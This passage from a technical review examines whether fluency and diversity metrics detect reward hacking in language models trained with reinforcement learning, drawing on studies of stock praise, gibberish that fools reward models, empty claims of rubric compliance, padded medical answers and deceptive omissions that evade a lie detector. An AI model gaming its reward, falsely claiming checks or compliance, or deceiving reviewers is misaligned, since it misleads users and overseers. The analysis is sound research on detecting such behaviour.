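Neither diversity score rises as the responses get longer. PPO has by far the highest distinct-1, but GPT-4 preferred its responses to the dataset's chosen responses only 32.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for RLOO with k = 4.

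The scores must come from responses pooled across prompts, since a single 60-token response with a distinct-1 of 0.10 would contain only six different tokens. Multiplying distinct-1 by the average length therefore gives the number of different tokens in the pool divided by the number of responses. This is about 5.6 for PPO, 6.1 for RLOO with k = 4, and 8.4 for DPO. PPO had the smallest vocabulary but the highest distinct-1 because its responses were so short. The vocabulary count instead favors longer texts, which have more room for new words, so it does not show that DPO was the most diverse either.

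Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that, compared with the other methods, RLOO and REINFORCE with a baseline "maintain fluency and diversity". They acknowledge that differences in length affect the scores. Their table has no row for the starting model, so readers cannot tell how much diversity the models lost in training. They do not present these figures as evidence against reward hacking, and they list overoptimization among the topics they did not study. Citing the figures as a sign that RLOO's gains are real therefore goes beyond what the paper claims.

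### Correcting for length

Shaib and colleagues found the same effect in text written by journalists. They summed distinct-1 through distinct-4, which gives a maximum score of 4. Whole news articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. The compression ratios were 2.62 and 2.37, which also made the full articles look less diverse. When they cut all texts to the length of the shortest text available for each article, the compression ratios were almost equal, at 2.268 and 2.274.

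Truncation makes scores comparable, but it discards the ends of long responses, along with any repetition there. It also means recomputing every score when someone adds a model with shorter responses.

*An Empirical Bayes Framework for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2023) reports three other corrections, all from linguistics. The moving-average type-token ratio computes distinct-1 in windows of 50 tokens and averages the results. MTLD is based on how long a stretch of text can get before its distinct-1 drops to 0.72. HD-D estimates how many different words a random sample of 42 words would contain.

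Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) keeps all the text and changes the denominator. As *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it,

EAD = N / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

where N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different tokens one would expect after drawing C tokens at random from a vocabulary in which all tokens are equally likely. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), which proposed the correction, found that ordinary distinct scores fell roughly linearly with length on several dialogue datasets, while the adjusted scores stayed steady.

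The correction can change which model looks more diverse. Suppose the scores in the table above come from 1,000 responses per method, the number Ahmadian and colleagues used to measure reward, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as LLaMA's does. EAD for single tokens would then be about 0.44 for PPO, 0.27 for DPO and 0.22 for RLOO with k = 4. The ratio of PPO's score to DPO's falls from more than 4 to 1.6, and DPO now scores higher than RLOO.

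But EAD barely changes the score of a short text. For one 100-token response and the same vocabulary, the denominator is 99.8 rather than 100, so EAD nearly equals distinct-1. The formula also assumes that every word is equally likely, while real text uses some words far more often than others. It is therefore safest to report response length with any diversity score, as Shaib and colleagues recommend, even when the score includes a length correction.

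### A hack that barely lowers distinct-2

Suppose a judge prefers answers that sound carefully checked. The policy learns to end every answer with "I checked every claim above against reliable sources and found no errors", although it has checked nothing. If each word is one token, this line adds 12 tokens to a 200-token answer and makes up 12/212, or 5.7%, of the resulting text.

The number of two-token sequences per answer rises from 199 to 211. In a large pool of answers to different prompts, almost all the added sequences are repeats, so the number of different sequences barely changes and distinct-2 is multiplied by about 199/211. The line can therefore lower the score by at most about 6%, for example from 0.43 to 0.41. The two RAFT models in the table differ by more than that, with scores of 0.47 and 0.43.

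Some of the other statistics are even worse at detecting the repeated closing line. Distinct-2 within a single answer may rise slightly, because the line contains no repeated pair of words. Statistics computed over 50-token windows miss the repetition, because no window contains two copies of the line. Cutting all answers to 200 tokens removes the line completely.

Self-repetition would expose it. The line contains nine four-token sequences, and in a pool of 500 answers, each sequence in one answer also occurs in the 499 others. That adds 9 × 499, or 4,491, to each answer's count, so its score is at least 8.4 if the logarithm is natural. In the tests by Shaib and colleagues, which also used 500 inputs, models' summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* scored between 3.6 and 4.9. However, a harmless closing line, such as an offer of further help, would raise the score just as much,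 so someone still has to read the repeated text and decide whether it exploits the reward.

### Diversity can fall without a hack

Preference training often makes responses more alike even when they get better. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarize Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then with PPO against a reward model. After PPO, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones more often than before. But the model's summaries of any one post became much less diverse, both in wording, measured by EAD, and in their embeddings. Diversity across different posts fell much less. An alarm based on diversity would have flagged a model that had improved, at least in GPT-4's judgment.

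In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced both performance and the diversity of responses to the same prompt, even though it should keep the policy closer to the more diverse starting model. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect their metrics work poorly on long responses, and note that models trained this way tend to write longer ones.

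*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates the effects of different training stages in Olmo 3, an open family of language models with published checkpoints from each stage. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured embedding-based diversity. One version of the model first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models, then went through DPO and then reinforcement learning. The imitation stage removed 62% of the original model's diversity. DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. Models that went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity on average.

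Reward hacking cannot explain the diversity lost during the imitation stage, because that stage had no reward. Anyone who compares the final model with the original could easily blame reward training for diversity lost earlier. The model from just before reward training is a better baseline.

Some loss of diversity is also desirable. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so removing errors makes answers more alike. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 56% for the original model to 93% for the final one. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct responses. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss there was among responses that met the requirements.

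Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, likewise propose measuring diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models had less varied words and sentence structures but scored higher on this measure. For a claim about reward hacking, however, the quality filter must not rely on the proxy reward, because a hacked response could then pass the filter.

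### Diversity can rise while responses get worse

A model's range of ideas can narrow even when distinct-n holds steady or rises. In the Olmo experiments, EAD on a story-writing task rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while embedding-based diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. EAD may have risen partly because original models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, which lowers the score. A judge model still preferred the final model's stories more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety is not evidence of a hack.

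When diversity is part of the reward, a policy can hack the diversity score. Chen and colleagues trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to solve GSM8K problems correctly and in varied ways. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and an embedding model turned them into vectors. The diversity reward was based on the determinant of the matrix of similarities between these vectors. This determinant is near zero if two solutions are almost the same, and grows as the vectors spread out. Unlike average distance, it stays low when the solutions form two tight clusters.

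At first, the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer. The policy learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. One response correctly found that Gretchen had 110 coins, then moved on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The correct answer earned the accuracy reward, and the irrelevant text made the response different from the others.

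Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would receive a lower reward. The policy then added text that was only superficially relevant. For example, after correctly adding up the time Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it invented and solved a new problem about Bobby walking his dog. They report that the hack disappeared when they used a reward model that scored the whole response.

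The paper gives examples of the hacked responses but no distinct-n scores for them. Distinct-n probably rose, since unrelated text adds new n-grams to solutions that otherwise share much of their wording, but this is an inference.

In a separate test, the same researchers did measure diversity rising as quality fell. They gave diversity more weight in training, this time with the reward model in place. On GSM8K, distinct-4 across ten responses to each problem rose from 0.54 to 0.88, while the share of problems solved on the first try fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. In a similar test on general instructions, distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average reward model score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A check that flags only drops in diversity would have passed both models.

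## Reward hacking that these metrics do detect

Fluency and diversity metrics can detect reward hacking when the exploit changes the wording a lot. This is most likely when training does little to keep the policy close to the reference model. Several experiments have produced clear cases.

### Why weakly constrained training produces odd text

Most proxy rewards measure only part of what makes a response good. A sentiment classifier measures how positive a film review is, but not whether it discusses the right film. Suppose the phrase "highly recommended" raises the score after any prompt. Every training batch then makes the phrase more likely, while an apt remark about one film earns reward only when that film comes up. The more the policy uses the phrase, the more training reinforces it, until many responses share the same few phrases.

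The KL penalty limits this drift. It makes a response's optimal probability proportional to ref(y) × exp(reward/β). If an exploit is 20 nats less likely than an ordinary answer under the reference model, it therefore needs 20β more reward to become equally common. That is 2 points when β is 0.1, but only 0.2 points when β is 0.01. Without a penalty, any reward advantage is enough. A weak penalty also does little to remove a stray foreign word that doesn't affect the reward.

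Text like this can change the metrics a lot. Stock phrases lower distinct-n across prompts, loops raise the repetition rate within a response, and gibberish raises perplexity. Suppose the average loss is 2 nats per token, and training replaces one token in ten with a token that has a probability of 1 in 50,000 under the scoring model, a loss of 10.8 nats. Even if the average loss on the other tokens stays the same, the overall average rises to 2.88 nats and the perplexity from 7.39 to about 18. The five altered tokens in the earlier example raised the perplexity only to 7.77.

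### Stock praise in film reviews

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues observed this kind of drift in early experiments with RL4LMs, their software library for training language models with reinforcement learning (*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, 2022). They trained the smallest GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In most runs, they adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. The table shows averages over five runs.

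| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Supervised, on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Without the penalty, the reward rose much further and both metrics got worse. Length cannot explain the drop in distinct-2, because every continuation was 48 tokens long. The policy had learned to write generic praise regardless of the prompt. It continued a thoughtful review of an Ingmar Bergman film by repeating "I highly recommend these movies!" and giving ratings out of 5.

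The policies in the other film-review runs with a KL penalty and the usual settings did not drift this far. Their average perplexity stayed below 36 and their distinct-2 above 0.27. Without the penalty, all four training methods tried had perplexities of at least 41 and distinct-2 scores below 0.27. A perplexity threshold of 38 would have separated the two groups, although such a threshold is easier to choose after seeing the results.

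Human ratings also indicate a problem with the policy trained without the penalty. Three people rated each of 100 continuations per model. Average coherence was 3.60 for the untrained model, 3.46 for PPO with the penalty and 3.16 for PPO without it. But the raters found the unpenalized policy's text much more positive, at 4.36 compared with 3.58 for the penalized one. The classifier's sentiment scores were therefore largely accurate. The policy exploited the reward's failure to measure whether the text made sense as a continuation of the review.

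The two metrics don't always agree. In another experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues changed the discount factor, which controls how much credit early tokens get for the final score. When every token got full credit, PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.651 and a perplexity of 41.0. They describe this result as reward hacking and unstable training. Distinct-2 was 0.295, almost the same as before training, so checking only diversity would have missed the problem.

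Distinct-2 can even move in the wrong direction. In another task, the model T5 had to write a sensible sentence using a given set of words. Policies that started without supervised training learned to repeat the given words, and kept hacking the reward even after the researchers subtracted a point for copying from the prompt. The KL penalty made things worse because it kept the policies close to a starting model that wrote nonsense on this task. Policies that started from a supervised model avoided the problem.

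Yet distinct-2 was above 0.5 for several of the hacked policies, up from 0.335 before training. Their sentences were slightly shorter, which tends to raise the score. Copying also produces different text for each prompt, so it doesn't necessarily reduce variety across prompts. Measuring the overlap between each response and its prompt would reveal the copying.

### Gibberish and modern reward models

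The classifier in the film-review experiment was a small model that judged only sentiment. Modern reward models judge whole answers and usually penalize nonsense, but some nonsense still gets very high scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* tested a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random strings of tokens −3.4. Strings found by optimizing against the reward model, with no KL penalty, averaged 33.6 in one version of the search and 43.8 in another. They consisted of repeated fragments and tokens from different languages.

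The reward model gives random strings low scores, so text does not score highly just for being unfamiliar. Optimization found particular kinds of gibberish that the model scores highly. A policy that produced them would probably trigger a check on repetition or perplexity, and anyone who read a few outputs would notice at once. However, the researchers deliberately designed their search to move away from natural language, so their results show that such exploits exist, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning finds them.

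### Comparing repetition with a second parser

*SAGA* directly compares surface metrics with a more independent check. Its reward comes from a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure. The project has two alarms for reward hacking besides its 15% limit on repeated four-token sequences. One goes off if the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), here over 20-token windows, falls by more than 0.10. The other goes off if the gap between the share of sentences that the training parser accepts and a quality score from a second parser, Stanza, exceeds 0.20.

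The Danish results show which check detected the reward hacking. Each pass rate is the percentage of continuations in which a parser found at least one valid sentence. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and sDPO is a variant of DPO that weights each training pair by its score.

| Danish model | Gap | MATTR | Training parser pass rate | Stanza pass rate |
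|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.899 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| DPO | 0.226 | 0.899 | 73.5 | 88.0 |
| GRPO | 0.202 | 0.899 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| sDPO | 0.175 | 0.902 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| SAGA, four passes | 0.072 | 0.913 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The gap flagged DPO and GRPO, while MATTR did not change for either. GRPO's result looks like a mild hack, because its pass rate rose by 8.5 points under the training parser but did not rise under Stanza. DPO's pass rate fell under the training parser and rose slightly under Stanza, so its flag is probably a false alarm unless another part of the reward rose.

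MATTR was unlikely to detect a problem in these runs because it was part of the reward. Training that rewards diversity should keep diversity up, so a steady score is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong. When the researchers removed the diversity term from the four-pass model, the training parser still accepted 98.5% of continuations, but the gap widened to 0.22.

MATTR did fall when outputs collapsed severely. In one run, where the reward was the parser's pass-or-fail verdict instead of a graded score, MATTR fell from about 0.90 to 0.66 and the gap reached 0.29. However, the pass rate under the training parser was 69%, no higher than before training. In another test, a small Icelandic model trained with ordinary DPO summarized Wikipedia articles, a task it was not trained on. Its MATTR was 0.113, or about two different tokens in each window of 20, compared with 0.776 for the untrained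 model. Its parse success also fell, from 34% to 1.5%. MATTR clearly detected degenerate text in both cases, but a hack also requires the proxy reward to rise.

The repetition threshold played little part. The repetition rates in the paper's results range from 0.002 to 0.022, so even the highest is about a seventh of the threshold. A threshold this high should cause few false alarms, but it can detect only extreme repetition.

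Held-out perplexity was also a poor guide. A Danish variant without a bonus for fully parsed text had a gap of 0.27, well above the threshold, but its perplexity on Wikipedia sentences was 12.2, better than the full method's 19.8.

Checking with a second parser also has limits. For Icelandic, Stanza was trained on texts written between the 10th and 18th centuries, and the gap was already 0.465 before any fine-tuning. The researchers therefore instead flagged models whose pass rate rose under the training parser but fell below its original level under Stanza. GRPO met this criterion, but its pass rate under Stanza fell by only one point on 400 prompts, which could easily be chance. The effect was larger for sDPO, whose pass rate rose 12.3 points under the training parser and fell 4.0 points under Stanza.

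### Would repetition alone have shown the hack in the fiction experiment?

Motwani and colleagues treat n-gram repetition as a common symptom of reward hacking. They argue that models exploit judges that fail to detect repeated wording. Their fiction experiment includes several other measures that can be used to check the repetition score. Its training objective had no KL penalty, and surface metrics should work best in that kind of training.

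| Model | Repetition score | Win rate against starting model | Score on a second writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | – | 77.0 |
| Trained on a fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Trained with criteria added one at a time | 7.52 | 73.9% | 80.9 |

The fixed-rubric model ranks last on the repetition score but above the starting model on both quality measures. On a third benchmark, three judge models also preferred its stories to the starting model's, though two did so only narrowly (the win rates were 61.1%, 53.9% and 51.7%). A reader who relied on repetition alone would have concluded that training made the model worse.

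The main evidence for reward hacking is that the win rate leveled off after a few hundred training steps while the reward kept rising. This suggests that much of the later gain in reward did not reflect better stories. The evidence would be the same if the repetition score had stayed at 11.51. The repetition scores alone show only that the fixed-rubric model repeats itself 18% more than the starting model.

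The fixed-rubric score rose by 2.07, while the score for the new method fell by 3.99, almost twice as much, so the rise may be within the normal range for reward training. Scores from several runs of each method would help settle this.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, but none of the stories came from the fixed-rubric model, so their judgments cannot show whether that model hacked its reward.

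Non-English tokens in some of the fixed-rubric model's stories were another warning sign. The paper's example is in the opening sentence of a story about a small-town reporter. These tokens look like a product of training, but a repetition score is poorly suited to detecting them, because a token that appears nowhere else creates new n-grams and so slightly lowers the repetition rate. Perplexity would barely change. In an 800-token story, one token with a loss 12 nats higher than that of the token it replaced raises perplexity by about 1.5%. Counting characters from unexpected alphabets would work much better.

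The paper's clearest sign of overoptimization comes from a different test, in which the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Measuring repetition throughout these runs would test whether it rises when quality starts to fall.

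### When surface metrics define the true objective

In some experiments, surface metrics detect overoptimization because the researchers used them to define it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to reply in everyday conversations, using two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely a reply matches a human-written one, counting synonyms as matches. The second depended on whether a classifier assigned the two replies the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

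To represent the true objective, they averaged six other metrics, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the values seen in their training runs. Three measured word overlap with the human reply. The other three, which they grouped as diversity metrics, were based on the number of unique three-token sequences, vocabulary size and the length of the longest reply.

Training on either reward without a KL penalty first raised this combined score, then lowered it as the reward continued to increase. Limiting each reward to its estimated turning point produced better final scores. This shows that limiting a proxy during training can protect a different measure.

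The decline in the combined score is much weaker evidence that surface metrics detect reward hacking. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the six metrics to make that score fall when training pushed the rewards too far, "not to directly model human preferences". The decline therefore cannot serve as an independent test of the metrics. To find out whether they detect worse replies, someone would have to compare the combined score with human ratings during training.

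### When an alarm is informative

A flag from these metrics is strong evidence of reward hacking only if they rarely flag sound models. In the earlier invented example, they flagged 120 of 300 hacked models and 70 of 700 sound ones. So 63% of the flagged models (120 of 190) were hacked, compared with 30% of all models.

A stricter threshold can make a flag much stronger evidence of hacking without making a pass any more reassuring. Suppose the threshold still catches all 100 models that write degenerate text but flags only 2% of the others. It then flags 104 hacked models and 14 sound ones, so a flagged model now has an 88% chance of being hacked. But 196 of the 882 models that pass are hacked too, so the chance for a model that passes is still 22%.

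To set such a threshold, researchers need to know how much the metrics vary among sound models. They can train several models with a strong KL penalty, check their quality independently, and measure the spread. They should choose the threshold before looking at the model they are testing, and leave the metric out of the reward. The earlier advice on matching lengths, sampling settings and baselines also applies.

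A drop in fluency or diversity suggests reward hacking only if the proxy reward rose. If the reward fell too, as it did when the forecasting model's responses grew very long, training more likely broke down.

Even then, the odd text may be a side effect that did not raise the reward. Researchers can test this by removing the repeated phrase or stray token from a sample of responses and scoring them again with the proxy reward. If the scores drop although the responses are no worse, the policy was earning reward for the odd text. If the scores stay the same, the text is still a defect worth fixing, but it does not explain the rise in reward.

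## Hacks in open-ended answers that read well

In the film-review experiment, repeated praise revealed the hack. Many other hacks change the wording much less, especially in tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice or explaining a scientific result. A reward model or a judge has to score these answers, and a policy can exploit scoring errors while still writing clear, grammatical prose.

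However, an answer that reads well would not necessarily pass a check of perplexity and distinct-n. The evidence that these metrics would miss a hack comes in three grades:

- Measured: researchers computed surface metrics on the hacked policy's responses, and the metrics stayed flat.
- Matched: researchers compared good and hacked responses with similar length and structure, which leaves the metrics little to detect.
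- Inferred: researchers did not report the metrics, and the only reason to expect flat values is that the hacked responses read well.

Measured evidence is the most convincing, but there seems to be little of it. The Danish GRPO model in the SAGA project comes close to providing it, but the variety measure that stayed flat was part of the model's reward. In one of the film-review runs, distinct-2 stayed flat but perplexity rose. The evidence for the hacks in open-ended answers described below is matched or inferred.

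Inferred evidence is the weakest, since hundreds of responses that each read well may still share the same phrases.

### Claiming to meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions. Each question came with a rubric. For example, one criterion for a question about the pH of water was to state that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

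The researchers compared two ways of preparing a small model for this training. In the baseline, a larger model saw the rubric and wrote answers meant to score well, and the small model learned to imitate them. In the alternative, on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's next-token probabilities. Both versions of the small model then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge.

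The baseline policy learned to describe a good answer instead of giving one. Asked to derive the Boltzmann distribution (the probabilities of a physical system's states) under an added constraint, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, claimed its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer a perfect score. The other policy wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

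To measure how common this was, the researchers searched for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the response. After 600 steps, the search flagged 75.2% of the baseline policy's responses and 1.7% of the other policy's. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore mere claims of compliance and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The baseline policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the other policy's from 0.894 to 0.889.

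The researchers regraded only flagged responses, so the second policy's average could have fallen by only 0.017 even if all of its flagged responses had gone from a perfect score to zero. Its small drop therefore shows that this policy rarely made such claims, not that the stricter instructions are fair to honest answers.

The 0.404 score also depends on the judge. In a separate set of held-out tests, GPT-4o-mini graded every response under similar instructions to ignore empty claims. It gave the baseline recipe 0.815 and the alternative 0.829 for the larger of two student models, and 0.682 and 0.735 for the smaller one. These scores may come from different points in training, so they do not contradict the large drop, but they are a reason not to treat 0.404 as the policy's true quality.

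The hack also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight of the baseline policy's responses received full marks on the rubric. The training method relies on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the rubric provided no training signal for these prompts.

The larger model's instructions, which were to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, may have contributed. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers still contained some claims of compliance, which the small model copied and reinforcement learning then amplified.

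In another baseline run, they asked the larger model only for a complete answer, and the policy found a different exploit, which was to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, but did neither. The judge gave this outline 30 out of 30.

After 896 steps, 42.6% of this policy's responses contained at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some flagged responses may have been legitimate, since good advice can also consist of instructions.

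That surface metrics would miss these two hacks is an inference, because *OPD Before RL* reports neither perplexity nor distinct-n, and its token entropy figures come from other runs. Claims of compliance in three-quarters of responses would probably lower distinct-n across prompts slightly, but the drop may be too small to notice, as with the false closing line described earlier.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

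The science experiment does not settle whether a policy can discover self-praise without first learning it from another model's answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by deliberately adding flaws to the scoring. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a format. The score without the bonus stood in for the true objective.

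The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four flaws on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy exploited the flaw. The score with the bonus kept rising, while the score without it fell or leveled off.

The table shows how the models trained to follow instructions did on two separate benchmarks. The first tests instruction following. In the second, Arena-Hard, a language model compares answers to general requests.

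| Model | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained with no planted flaw | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The instruction-following score of the model rewarded for self-praise fell by a quarter, but its Arena-Hard score was the highest of the five models. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge may favor the same style. The model scored only 0.2 points above the original, so Arena-Hard shows no real gain, but it doesn't reflect the loss in instruction following either.

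Training on health questions had a similar effect. The score on a health benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when the reward had no planted flaw and fell to 36.1 when the reward included a bonus for self-praise.

Here too, the evidence about surface metrics is inferred. Such hacks also probably arise by accident less easily than the results suggest, because a real judge's preference for self-praise may be weaker or less consistent than a fixed bonus of 0.5.

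### Length, lists and disclaimers

A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B checked the criteria and agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of them. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

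The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. Its members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the two models' answers differed.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
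| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The main problem was the rubrics, since the same panel preferred the trained model when it used them. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

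The policy's gains followed these weights. The satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria about including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria about avoiding something. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for criteria about safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. A policy can satisfy these criteria by adding the same sentence to every answer.

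Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompts at different stages of training. Answers that included more of what the rubric asked for tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much of the rubric the answers covered (−0.01). This suggests that the added errors came mostly from making more claims, though the researchers caution that these correlations do not establish the cause.

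A weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, made the problem worse because it also misapplied the rubrics. Of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied, the weighted share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With the stronger checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so someone watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

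The checkers made the same kinds of mistakes whether they were weak or strong. In 36.0% of more than 53,000 cases, the checker accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. An answer can have any of these faults and still be fluent.

Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) groups such behavior as linguistic reward hacking, which satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its intent. It includes padding, empty claims of compliance, and sacrificing one criterion to meet another, for example by refusing harmless requests to seem safe. Shan and Shao present this grouping as a synthesis of earlier work, not an established finding.

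The evidence on surface metrics is again inferred, and length alone may well have moved both metrics here. But correcting for length could remove the only visible trace of the hack, so growth in length is worth reporting separately as a possible sign of hacking.

### Why correcting for length is not enough

Researchers can also remove the incentive for padding by correcting for length during training. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tried this with direct alignment methods such as DPO. They report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the length correction did not remove overoptimization. A policy that no longer gains from padding can still exploit any other feature that is overvalued in the preference data.

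Formatting is one such feature, though some formats are hard to learn. In the experiment with planted flaws, the policy began to exploit the bonus for a format at step 301, and its use of that format then grew unusually slowly. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and every other feature at least 95% of the time. A more capable model might therefore exploit the same flaw faster.

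### A probability measure that uses the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a statistic based on token probabilities that takes the rubric into account and is more informative than perplexity. They sample responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then remove the rubric and calculate how much less probable the same responses are under the policy. The average difference per token measures how far the policy's normal behavior is from its behavior with the rubric in its prompt.

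Within each of the four main training runs, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of them. It takes much less compute than running three large judges and, unlike the training reward, it showed when to stop a run with a weak checker.

However, the measure cannot show that the rubric itself is flawed, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including the rubric's mistakes. In the medical run with the stronger checker, the measure kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without rubrics preferred the starting model.

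### Templated openings and fluent omissions

Repeated openings are easier to spot than padding, but they don't always indicate worse answers. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, models received a set of facts, some embarrassing, and a user's question. A small model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately". It usually continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later turned to other matters with "However".

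Many of these templated answers were truthful. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* suggests that the model learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards regardless of content. A drop in diversity would reveal the template, but not whether the model disclosed the facts. Other rewards favor different formulas. For example, a reward model described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gave high scores to apologies.

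The same study contains a hack that is more harmful and harder to see. Its reward models learned from simulated preferences between a truthful and a deceptive answer. If a lie detector missed the deception, the simulated labeler chose the deceptive answer about 73% of the time. The labeler represents a low-cost reviewer who believes plausible lies.

In one experiment, the researchers set the detector to catch about 70% of lies and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge classified 30% of the original model's responses as deceptive. The share rose to 47% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% after reinforcement learning. The figures were 23.5%, 39% and 57.5% with an older, more lenient version of the judge's instructions.

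A human annotator reviewed the 33 responses from the final model on which the two versions disagreed, without knowing which version had given which label. The annotator agreed with the newer version on 28, so the final model's rate is probably closer to 74%.

In one example, a museum curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala. The model had information that a prized Ming vase was probably a counterfeit, but it replied that preparations were going smoothly and praised the addition of a new Chippendale desk. The older version of the judge labeled this reply truthful, while the newer version and the annotator labeled it deceptive. The deception lies in leaving out the problem with the vase, so the text itself is not repetitive or garbled.

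This case comes close to measured evidence. The study checked for odd tokens and templates and found only mild problems in the Llama models, mainly stock phrases such as "Certainly" and closing offers of more information. But a language model judged the outputs, so the check does not show that perplexity and distinct-n stayed flat.

The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty throughout training, partly to avoid reward hacking. These adjustments may have prevented odd text, but they did not prevent deception.

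### False authority, off-topic answers and flattery

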